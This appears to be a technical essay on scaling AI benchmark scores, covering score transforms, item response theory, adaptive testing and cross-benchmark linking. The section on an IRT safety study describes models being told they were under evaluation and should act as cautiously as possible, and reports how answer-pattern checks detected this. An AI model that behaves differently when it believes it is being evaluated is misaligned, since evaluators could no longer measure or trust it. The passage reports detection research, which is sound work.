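The asymmetric logistic combines the two ideas by giving each of the k steps its own logistic curve. *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items* applies it to questions that show the options one at a time. A test-taker earns the mark only by rejecting every wrong option shown and accepting every right one, so success can require several correct decisions. The paper cites simulations by Lee and Bolt in which the estimated asymmetry gave information about the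 number of steps in a question.

Log error rate fits the opposite case, where one success is enough. If a model makes k independent attempts and a checker accepts any correct one, the model fails only when every attempt fails, with probability (1−p)^k. Each extra attempt therefore adds the same amount, −ln(1−p), to the negative log of the overall failure rate. The complementary log-log is the open-ended version of this scale, and doubling the number of attempts raises it by 0.69 for every model.

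None of these explanations fits a typical benchmark very well. Steps are rarely independent, since a model may correct an early mistake or carry an error through the whole task. A benchmark also usually mixes one-step questions with long ones, so its average score need not follow the curve of any single question.

### The arcsine square root

The arcsine square root is designed to make the sampling error the same at every score, and is not based on a similar account of how answers arise. The variance of a score p on n questions is p(1−p)/n, and the slope of arcsin(√p) is 1/(2√(p(1−p))). Multiplying the variance by the square of the slope cancels p and leaves 1/(4n). On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is about 0.036 whether the score is 50% or 95%, while in logits it more than doubles over that range.

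The arcsine transform was popular in ecology. In *The arcsine is asinine*, Warton and Hui (2011) found that 20 of the 51 papers that analysed proportions in one journal in 2008 and 2009 used it. They argue that people should stop using it. It makes the variance roughly constant only if every score comes from the same number of trials, and the approximation is worse near 0% and 100%. The slope of a fitted line also has no simple meaning, whereas a slope in logits gives the factor by which the odds change.

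Their most serious objection is that an extrapolated line on the arcsine scale can keep rising while the score it predicts falls, because the sine function goes up and down. In one of their examples, the fitted line rises with the time a leaf takes to expand, yet it predicts the same 0.42% loss of leaf area at 5.35 days as at 19 days, and a larger loss for leaves that expand in less than 5.35 days.

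The same would happen with benchmarks. Suppose a line of models improves from 50% to 80% in a year, and an analyst extends the trend in equal steps on the arcsine scale. The predictions for the next three years are 98%, 97% and 77%.

The arcsine transform still has defenders. Laurencelle and Cousineau (2023), in *Analysis of proportions using arcsine transform with any experimental design*, use it to compare success rates between groups, where a known, constant variance is convenient. *Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, a reply to Warton and Hui, argues that the logit does not stabilise the variance and that logistic regression produces too many false alarms. The point about variance is correct for logit-transformed scores, but logistic regression on the counts of right and wrong answers allows for the unequal variance. In Warton and Hui's simulations, it was usually better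 at detecting real differences.

This dispute hardly matters for an open-ended ability scale, because the arcsine scale runs from 0 to 1.57 and so is bounded, like the percentage scale. The arcsine scale is still reasonable for testing whether two models differ on one benchmark.

### How far the data can settle the choice

Scores from a single benchmark can't show which curve is right, because an analyst can make any curve fit them perfectly by moving the models along the scale. Evidence about the curve comes only from comparing scores across tests or with a measurable quantity such as time or computing power. Even then, the curves differ mainly where the data contain little information.

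If we scale the logit and probit curves to agree at 50% and 90%, they stay within about a percentage point of each other in between. Where the probit curve predicts 99.9%, the logit curve predicts 99.5%, which is five times as many errors. But on 198 questions, that is only one mistake on average instead of 0.2. A perfect score would favour the probit by only about two to one, even if we already knew the model's ability.

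Ho and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to compare their logistic curve with a clipped straight line on all 1,324 scores in their data, predicting each tenth of the scores from the other nine tenths. Both versions have 253 parameters.

| | Logistic curve | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| R² (share of variation explained) | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| AIC (lower is better) | −6,490 | −6,472 |

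The clipped line does slightly better on the first two measures, and the logistic curve does slightly better on the third. Because the curves have the same number of parameters, the AIC should favour the one with the smaller squared error, so the mismatch probably means that the figures come from different calculations. The AIC values imply squared errors about half as large as those in the table, which is what fitting all the data at once would be expected to produce. Either way, the two curves perform almost equally well.

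The clipped line and the logistic curve fit the data almost equally well, as expected, since the typical prediction error is about ten percentage points and a well-placed clipped line stays within about six points of a logistic curve. On the line, going from 98% to 99% is the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 51%, while on the logistic curve it is about 18 times as large. The logistic curve's good fit is therefore no evidence that points near the ceiling represent larger gains.

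*EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how agents improve with experience in an environment, had the same difficulty. It fitted several S-shaped curves to scores over the logarithm of time, including the logistic, the probit, the Gompertz (a log-log curve) and the Weibull (a complementary log-log curve). The curves fitted almost equally well, so the paper chose between them by the mechanism each one implies. On the logistic curve, growth is proportional to y(1−y), where y is the share of the achievable score reached. The paper interprets y as skills the agent can reuse and 1−y as what remains to learn.

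The paper rejects the Weibull partly because that curve corresponds to repeated independent attempts, and agents that remembered their earlier work did better than such attempts with the same total budget. This argument is sensible for an agent learning within one environment, but it doesn't carry over to comparing different models on a benchmark, where no single learner builds on its earlier successes.

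Larger datasets show some difference in how well the curves fit. Robitzsch (2022), in *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data*, fitted 11 models to answers from 13,000 students in PISA, an international school test. Among the logistic, log-log and complementary log-log models with one difficulty per question, the log-log fitted best in mathematics and the logistic fitted best in reading and science. The mathematics result is consistent with the p^k explanation, since mathematics problems often need several steps, but other features of the questions could produce the same pattern.

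Robitzsch nevertheless argues against choosing a curve by fit alone, because the curve also determines how much each question counts. In the simple logistic model, a correct answer counts the same whether the question is easy or hard. With the log-log curve, a correct answer to a hard question counts for more, which the test's designers may not have wanted.

### Extrapolating to larger models

Predicting scores outside the fitted range is a harder test of a curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared an S-shaped curve with a power law, in which the gap to the ceiling shrinks by a constant factor each time the computing power doubles. A power law fitted to results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the real curve levelled off near 65%. The S-shaped curve was much more stable. The power law gave the right ceiling only when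 the fit was restricted to large amounts of computing power, where the two curves behave alike.

A power law can do better when the analyst applies it to a transformed score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy after correcting for guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a certain increase in C halves −ln Q. Repeating it would take a model from 40% to 63%, then 80%, then 89%. Taking logarithms again gives −ln(−ln Q) = α ln C − ln A, so this is a straight line on the log-log scale. They chose it because an ordinary power law for raw accuracy can't bend upward at first, as the scores on some benchmarks did.

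In 130 experiments, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For the main forecasts, they used 20 training tokens per parameter. They fitted the curve to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger.

They also tried two-step methods, which first predict the probability a model gives to the right answer and then convert it to accuracy with a straight line or a logistic curve. The average error, as a percentage of the true score, was 1.96% for their formula, compared with 6.67% for the two-step method with a line and 6.35% with a logistic curve.

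The advantage is large, but it doesn't show that log accuracy is better than the logit. The two-step methods use a different final curve from the new formula, but they also have an extra step where errors can build up. A fair test would fit logits directly to computing power, and the paper doesn't report one. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits logits directly, after subtracting the guessing rate, and finds the result similar to an S-curve fitted to raw accuracy. It doesn't compare either with log accuracy.

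The comparison also seems to cover fewer benchmarks than Krajewski and colleagues state. They describe the errors as averages over all benchmarks, but 1.96% matches the average for just five multiple-choice tests in their detailed results. Over all 12 benchmarks, the average error is 4.72% for the formula and 4.96% for a more flexible curve with a bend in it, and each was more accurate on six. On the five tests, the flexible curve fitted the training data more closely but predicted the larger models' results less accurately, which is a good reason not to choose a curve by its fit to the training data.

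### Checking a result with a second curve

The data rarely show which curve is right, so the practical question is whether a conclusion depends on the choice. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use logits to estimate how much of the difference between 809 models comes from computing power and how much from their developers' methods. They repeat the analysis with an asymmetric logit, which replaces p/(1−p) with p^v/(1−p^v), for v = 0.7 and v = 1.2. (Their printed formula omits the logarithm, probably by mistake.) They describe the results as "very similar".

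This check is useful but mild. With v = 1.2, the step from 1% to 10% grows by 18%, while the step from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes. The best score in their data rises from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.54 logits, compared with 2.67 when v = 1.2 and 2.36 when v = 0.7. Any conclusion that depended on differences this small would have been fragile anyway. Since no model scores above 85%, the check doesn't test what happens near the ceiling, where the choice of curve matters most.

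Rankings usually depend less on the choice of curve than other results do. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which estimates ability from both the accuracy and the length of a model's reasoning, argues that a wrong link function typically rescales the estimates without changing their order. Robitzsch found that averages also change little. On a scale where students' scores have a standard deviation of 100, the choice among all 11 models moved a country's average reading score by only 2.4 points on average. The choice had more effect on the spread of scores within a country and on the scores of its weakest and strongest students. In Finland, it added twice as much uncertainty to the spread of reading scores as the sampling of students did. Some of the 11 models also allow for guessing or careless mistakes, so these differences don't come only from the shape of the curve.

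Rankings from a simple average over a few tests depend more on the choice of curve. In the earlier example, Model A scored 50% and 99% on two tests, and Model B scored 75% and 80%. A is ahead on average in logits, probits and log error rate, but B is ahead in log accuracy. Averaging log accuracy ranks models by the product of their accuracies. If the tasks are independent, that product is the chance of completing a job that needs one success on each kind of task, which is 49.5% for A and 60% for B.

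Trends can be more sensitive still. The best ARC-AGI-2 scores in the first table of the opening section were 3.0%, 37.6%, 92.5% and 95.8%. The gains between them look like this on five scales:

| Scale | May to December 2025 | December 2025 to July 2026 | July to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 34.6 | 54.9 | 3.3 |
| Logit | 2.97 | 3.02 | 0.61 |
| Probit | 1.56 | 1.76 | 0.29 |
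| Log-log | 1.28 | 2.53 | 0.60 |
| Complementary log-log | 2.74 | 1.70 | 0.20 |

The first two periods are each about seven months long. From the first to the second, progress held steady in logits, nearly doubled on the log-log scale, and slowed by more than a third on the complementary log-log scale. The steady rate in logits therefore comes from the choice of curve. The 3.0% is also low enough to be mostly noise, which makes the first column even less reliable.

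The later slowdown appears on all five scales, and the monthly gain falls by more than half on each. However, changing the curve does not reduce the large sampling error in the last gain.

Anyone who reports a result in logits should repeat the analysis with at least one other curve and say whether the conclusion still holds. The second curve should differ from the logit at the end of the range where most scores lie. For scores near 100%, the complementary log-log is a more demanding check than the log-log, which is almost the same as the logit there.

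## Item response theory: estimating ability from individual questions

All the curves so far start from one percentage per benchmark, which doesn't show whether two models with the same score solved the same questions. Item response theory (IRT) starts from the individual answers, arranged in a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each question, or item. Each cell holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. IRT then fits an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question that together predict the cells as well as possible.

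### The Rasch model

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance of a right answer as

P = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the AI model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and both are in logits. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One logit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and two logits below, 12%.

The logit of P is just θ − b, so if two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ face the same item, their logits differ by (θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂. The difficulty cancels. Suppose one model has ability 1 and another has ability 0. On an easy item with difficulty −2 they succeed 95% and 88% of the time, and on a hard item with difficulty 2 they succeed 27% and 12% of the time. The gaps are 7 and 15 percentage points, but on both items the first model's odds are 2.7 times the second's. Georg Rasch called this property specific objectivity. It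 makes it possible to compare models that took different items, as long as the difficulties are known and the formula holds. (Whether it also makes the logit a true unit of ability is a separate dispute.)

In the Rasch model, the number of right answers also contains all the information about ability, so it makes no difference which items they were. Suppose an AI model answers two items, with difficulties −1 and 1, and gets exactly one right. The chance that it solved only the easy one is proportional to e^(θ+1), and the chance that it solved only the hard one is proportional to e^(θ−1). The ratio is e², or about 7.4 to 1, whatever θ is. A weak model and a strong model that each got one item right are therefore equally likely to have solved the easy one, so knowing which item it was doesn't help us estimate ability.

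The same holds for any number of items. The probability of a whole set of answers is

e^(θS − B) / [(1 + e^(θ−b₁)) × (1 + e^(θ−b₂)) × …]

where S is the number of right answers and B is the sum of the difficulties of the items answered correctly. The particular items affect only B, which doesn't involve θ. Statisticians therefore call S a sufficient statistic for ability, and Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, give the full proof.

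In the Rasch model, an AI model that solves a hard item but fails an easy one gets the same ability estimate as one that does the reverse, provided their other answers match, because the surprising success and the surprising failure cancel exactly.

The best estimate of ability is the θ at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. With three items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, any two right answers give an ability of 0.80, any one gives −0.80, and all three give infinity. So if every model takes the same items, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their percentages and changes only the spacing between them.

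### The item as an opponent

Chess ratings use the same formula. The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 gives the chance that one player beats another as σ(θ₁ − θ₂), the logistic function of the difference in their strengths. Replacing the second player with an item gives the Rasch model, in which a right answer counts as a win for the AI model and a wrong answer as a loss.

Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry strengths on a different scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so one logit is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. After each game, the system adjusts a player's rating:

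new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

Here the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. A model rated 1500 that faces an item rated 1700 has an expected result of 0.24. With K = 32, a right answer adds 24 points and a wrong one takes away 8. (The formula for the expected result in *AI Measurement Science* has the two ratings the wrong way round.)

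Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers, ranks models with this kind of rating. It compares models directly, whereas a benchmark compares them through their results on the items they have in common. An IRT fit also usually uses all the results at once, while Elo updates after every game, so its ratings keep fluctuating even when no player's strength is changing.

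### Slopes and guessing

In the Rasch model all items have the same slope. The two-parameter model gives each item its own:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

With a slope a of 2, the chance of success rises from 12% to 88% as ability goes from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above. With a slope of 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%. The steeper item better separates models whose abilities are close to its difficulty.

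With slopes that vary by item, the model loses both of the Rasch model's special properties. The difference between two models' log-odds of answering an item correctly becomes a(θ₁ − θ₂), which changes with the item's slope a. The total number of correct answers is no longer a sufficient statistic for ability, because each correct answer is now weighted by its item's slope.

The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor c:

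P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

With c at 0.25, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, halfway between the floor and 100%. But c can differ from the rate for blind guessing. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted all three models to benchmark answers in several languages and describes c as also covering other success that doesn't depend on knowledge. For example, a question with two absurd options might have a floor near 50%.

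| Statistical model | Chance of a right answer | What determines the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | σ(θ − b) | The number of right answers |
| Two-parameter | σ(a(θ − b)) | The sum of the slopes of the items answered correctly |
| Three-parameter | c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)) | The whole pattern of answers |

Truong and Koyejo describe two approaches to choosing a model. Rasch's followers hold that a proper test must fit his model. Other statisticians start from the data and add parameters when the simpler model fits badly.

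### Estimating abilities and items together

Knowing the difficulties would make the abilities easy to estimate, and the reverse is also true, but at the start we know neither. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a common solution, which is to alternate:

1. Choose rough starting values for every ability, slope and difficulty.
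2. Hold the items fixed and find the ability that best explains each AI model's answers.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the slope and difficulty that best explain the answers to each item.
4. Rescale the results and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

The procedure may settle on a solution that is not the best one overall.

The rescaling is necessary because the answers don't fix the scale's zero or, in the two-parameter model, its unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions the same. So does doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Analysts often set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 in some reference group of models. A unit is then one standard deviation of that group's abilities, not one logit, and it would be larger for a group whose abilities vary more.

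Another approach, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that abilities follow a given distribution, usually a bell curve. It first estimates the item parameters by averaging over all the abilities a model might have, then estimates each model's ability. Analysts can also add priors, which are assumptions about which values are plausible. A prior is one way to keep the ability estimate finite for a model with a perfect score.

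Adding questions makes the ability estimates more precise but does little for the estimates of each question's parameters, such as its difficulty. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in abilities shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, and the error in question parameters did the same with the number of AI models. Halving the error in difficulty therefore takes four times as many models.

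### Why the logit of the overall score is a different number

If every item had the same slope and difficulty, the logit of the overall score would rise linearly with ability. But real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and averaging different logistic curves does not give a logistic curve.

Suppose half the items have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, and every item follows the Rasch model exactly:

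| Ability | Score on easy half | Score on hard half | Overall score | Logit of overall score | Gain in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 50.0% | 0.00 | |
| 1 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 63.1% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 74.9% | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 73.1% | 86.5% | 1.86 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 | 0.90 |

Raising ability from 0 to 1 increases the logit of the overall score by only 0.20, while raising it from 3 to 4 increases the logit by 0.77. A model at ability 0 already solves nearly all the easy items but is still far from solving the hard ones, so a small improvement changes few answers. If models started at ability 0 and steadily gained one unit a year, their progress on the logit scale would appear to speed up almost fourfold between the first year and the fourth.

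This example is extreme. If the difficulties followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, a one-unit increase in ability would raise the overall score by about 0.7 logits in the middle of the range and by more than 0.8 between abilities of 3 and 4. The score would then follow a flatter logistic curve fairly closely. This is one reason statistical models that treat a whole benchmark as a single item give each benchmark its own slope.

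The spread of difficulties also affects how quickly a benchmark saturates. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of evaluation results, fitted an IRT model to several datasets. Wordle Arena, which is based on a word-guessing game, had higher and more varied difficulties than GPQA. The paper suggests that GPQA may therefore go quickly from hard to saturated, while Wordle Arena continues to have challenging cases.

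### Shorter tests during training

Much of the IRT work on language models aims to make testing cheaper. Recent studies build on two projects from 2024, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, which used IRT to shrink popular benchmarks to between 1% and 3% of their items. Critics soon called this a "false promise" because results from these short tests fluctuated more than ordinary accuracy did.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) chooses items separately for each model. In the two-parameter model, an item's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's slope and P is the chance of success. This is greatest when P is 50%, and doubling the slope quadruples that maximum. The method gives a model the most informative item for its current estimated ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats.

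They estimated the slopes and difficulties on six benchmarks from the answers of 102 language models. They then followed six other models through training, with 61 to 94 saved versions of each. With 100 items per benchmark, the results were:

| Measure | Accuracy on random items | Ability from random items | Ability from chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting rank on a similar benchmark (lower is better) | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
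| Fluctuation during training (lower is better) | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Correlation between training time and result (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Replacing accuracy with ability produced most of the improvement in predicting ranks. Fluctuation fell mostly because of the choice of items. The critics were right about the earlier method, tinyBenchmarks, which scored 30.5 for fluctuation, worse than plain accuracy on random items. With 500 items, the errors in predicting ranks were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so the advantage nearly disappeared.

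The method also helped near the ceiling. In the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had levelled off, but its estimated ability on 500 chosen items kept rising. This works only while the benchmark still has items that are hard for the model and have well-estimated difficulties. Items that none of the 102 models solved all received practically the same maximum difficulty, so they can't show how far ahead a stronger model is. Although the formula has no upper limit, the models and items used to build a scale limit how high it can measure. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the scale regularly with newer models.

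### Do items have different slopes?

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested the Rasch model's assumption of equal slopes. They collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. They counted safe answers as right and removed items on which all the models got the same result, which left 5,067 items.

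A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two models fit the data, rejected equal slopes on all eight benchmarks. The AIC, which penalises extra parameters, also favoured unequal slopes on all eight. But the BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured the Rasch model on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty and use the two-parameter model throughout.

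Their published figures show how close the decision was. If the slopes were equal, each added slope would still raise twice the log-likelihood by about 1 point by chance. The actual gain works out at between 2.6 and 5.7 points per slope. AIC requires 2 points, and BIC requires about 5.1 with this many models. So the slopes probably differ, but there is too little data to estimate most of them well.

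Adding a guessing floor improved the AIC on only one benchmark. This is not surprising, because models answer these tests with free-form replies instead of picking an option.

In this study, about ten items chosen to suit the model predicted its full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items on three of the eight benchmarks. But with 50 items, random items did as well or better on five of the eight.

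The pattern of answers can also show that a model is not behaving as expected, for example because it fails easy items while passing hard ones. This holds even in the Rasch model, where the pattern carries no information about ability. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied only to certain requests, checking the pattern detected at least 90% of the runs, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. When it applied to every request, the check detected only 35%, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the model's ability estimate with its earlier one detected 84% of those runs.

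### Predicting scores on unseen tasks

A more demanding test is whether abilities estimated on some tasks predict results on others. For this test, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, built WILD, a dataset of 65 language models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they estimated the item parameters from 55 models. They then gave the other ten models a small number of items and predicted their scores on tasks the models had not taken.

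The average error over 112 such tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128. These results come from a version of IRT with several abilities per model, which did better than the ordinary two-parameter model.

An error of 7 points is quite good for 16 questions. Part of it is unavoidable, since each task's score came from 128 held-out items. On a task with a true success rate near 50%, even a prediction of exactly that rate would miss the observed score by about 3.5 points on average. But an error of 7 points is too large to separate the best models, which are often only a point or two apart.

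The test models were also chosen at random from the same 65 models as the others, and the main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The result is therefore good evidence that a few items can place a similar model on the scale, but much weaker evidence about models stronger than all those used to set it.

### Many items, few models

Psychologists and educational testers usually have thousands of test-takers and relatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks have the reverse. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied a neural version of IRT to 41,871 items, and WILD has nearly 1,700 items for every model.

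This makes the item parameters imprecise. If half of 65 models solve an item, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 0.25 logits, even if we know every model's ability exactly. If only two solve it, the standard error is at least 0.7. So the difficulty estimates are among the least precise for the hardest items, which are the most useful for comparing the best models.

Slopes are even harder to estimate. If an item perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, the best-fitting slope is infinite. To check how much this matters, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and checked whether the 25 items with the steepest slopes in the first half were also steep in the second. On AdvBench, one of the tests of harmful requests, these items kept only 28% of their slope without priors and 68% with them, so choosing the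 steepest items without such a correction mostly selects for luck.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods on simulated data, where the true abilities and difficulties are known. The simulations covered 18,000 conditions and were based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the abilities did not follow a bell curve.

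Model abilities may well not follow a bell curve, since a typical collection has clusters of similar models from the same developers. Adding more models from a public leaderboard may not help much. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most of the thousands of entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models, and near-copies add less information than independent models would.

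The parameters also depend on which models took the test. Takayama and Shimizu fitted the two-parameter model to answers from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using 6,544 entries, mostly from an archived version of that leaderboard. The estimated slope was zero, meaning that more able models did no better, for 121 of the 270 items in high school mathematics but only 5 of the 193 in high school government and politics. The mathematics questions may have been too hard for nearly all of these models rather than bad, and answers from a stronger group could give them quite different slopes.

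### Equal accuracy, unequal ability

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that choosing IRT also means choosing a definition of capability. This is a different objection, and more data would not remove it. Capability is usually defined as the share of questions a model gets right, but when questions have unequal slopes, two models with the same share can receive different abilities.

Suppose a test has four items of equal difficulty, two with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of 0.5. One model solves only the two steep items, and another solves only the two shallow ones. Both score 50%, but the two-parameter model estimates the first's ability at 0.86 and the second's at −0.86.

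In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Vidal reported that Gemini 3 Pro's estimated ability was almost one standard deviation higher than Claude Opus 4.1's, although Gemini answered only two more of the 337 questions correctly (247 versus 245).

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the slopes differ. A shallow slope can be a sign of a faulty question, since a wrong answer key may mark the best models' correct answers as wrong, and it makes sense to give faulty questions less weight. Hofmann and colleagues found many mislabelled questions among the shallow items. Samples of 100 MMLU items chosen by their method contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in random samples.

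But an item also gets a shallow slope if it tests a skill that has little to do with the rest of the benchmark, because the slope measures how well an item agrees with the other items. Suppose a test has 95 questions on algebra and five on geometry, and models good at one are often poor at the other. The fit will give the geometry questions little weight, however important geometry is to the user.

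Jo and Wilson don't claim that either definition is better. They ask evaluators to state which one they are using.

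## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Estimating the difficulty of individual questions requires each model's answers to them, but for many benchmarks only overall scores are available. Researchers can still use the logistic model from item response theory by treating a whole benchmark as one item. They then use the scores of models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard those benchmarks are relative to one another. This method, which statisticians call linking, lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

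### Linking through a shared model

Suppose Model A takes an easy test and a hard test, Model B takes only the hard one, and Model C takes only the easy one. We give both tests a slope of 1 and set the easy test's difficulty to 0.

A scores 88% on the easy test, which is 2 logits, so its ability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard test, which is −1 logit, so the hard test's difficulty is 1 unit above A's ability, at 3. B scores 73% on the hard test, which is 1 logit, so its ability is 4. C scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0. B is therefore 4 units above C, although they have no test in common.

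| AI model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability if the hard test's slope is 1 | Ability if the hard test's slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 27% | 2 | 2 |
| B | not taken | 73% | 4 | 3 |
| C | 50% | not taken | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how much the estimates depend on the slope. With a slope of 2, A's score of −1 logit puts it only half a unit below the hard test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 2.5 instead of 3. B is half a unit above it, at 3. The gap between B and C shrinks by a quarter, even though the scores are the same.

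We can't tell from A's two scores which slope is right, but a second shared model can help. If that model scores 73% on the easy test, its ability is 1, and its expected score on the hard test is 12% with a slope of 1 and 5% with a slope of 2. On a test of 100 questions, the difference is only seven right answers, so in practice estimating a slope well takes several shared models.

The link also adds sampling error. If each test has 100 questions and both slopes are known to be 1, the 4-unit gap has a standard error of 0.49. The standard error would be 0.30 if we knew the difficulties exactly, and 0.36 with four shared models that scored about the same as A.

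An unusual shared model is a more worrying problem. Suppose A's developer trained it on questions much like those in the easy test, which raised its score there from 73% to 88%. The hard test's true difficulty would then be 2, and B would be only 3 units above C. No one could detect the mistake from B's or C's own scores.

Some pairs of benchmarks have no models in common and have to be linked through other benchmarks. Comparing GSM8K with FrontierMath, for example, means going through OTIS Mock AIME, and the errors of both links add up.

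### Fitting 38 benchmarks together

With dozens of benchmarks, it is better to fit everything at once than to work along chains. Ho and colleagues use the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The wider the mix of easy and hard tasks, the shallower the slope.

The model is fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty on large parameter values. This usually takes a few seconds.

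The error is measured in percentage points rather than logits, so it stays finite when a model scores 100%. A prediction of 99% would be only one point off. The disadvantage is that scores near the ceiling do little to separate models, since moving a prediction from 99% to 99.9% hardly reduces the error.

As with single questions, the scores alone don't fix the scale's zero or its unit. Ho and colleagues fix both by using WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, as an anchor, with its difficulty set to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 parameters to estimate (179 abilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes), with about five scores per parameter.

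One unit on their scale is therefore one logit on WinoGrande. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so their expected WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%. If another benchmark were the anchor, the two models would have different ability values, but the fit would describe the same relationships.

Ho and colleagues tried other anchors, and the estimates barely changed. The small differences probably come from the penalty on large values, since shifting or stretching the scale changes which values are large. Choosing an anchor fixes the scale, but a unit at the top may not represent the same gain in capability as a unit at the bottom.

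### How well the fit works

The formula's R² of 0.86 in cross-validation partly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. A stricter test measures how well the formula explains differences between models on a single benchmark. On this test, the average R² is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

Ho and colleagues also compared their estimates of model ability with the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. A straight line fitted to ability and the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85. The researchers then repeated the fit with individual benchmarks in place of ability. Only 18 of the 38 shared enough models with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached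 0.97, but with only about ten models.

This is decent evidence that combining benchmarks measures something that most individual benchmarks don't. The same check would be less independent for Epoch AI's current index, because it includes METR's time horizons as a benchmark.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. They estimated abilities separately on benchmarks that leading developers report in their own publications and on benchmarks that they don't. Separate fits have separate scales, so each pair needed an anchor that appeared in both sets, and they repeated the comparison with many anchors. On average, models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the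 result is weak evidence of such training at most.

### New benchmarks and divided benchmarks

Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the logistic curve, where many combinations of slope and difficulty fit about equally well.

Suppose the best model has an ability of 2.6 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is then 3.6 if its slope is 4, or 4.5 if its slope is 2. That difference is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Weaker models don't help much in determining which slope is right, because a model with an ability of 2.1 would have an expected score of 0.3% in the first case and 0.7% in the second. Only a model that scores well above zero can distinguish the two cases.

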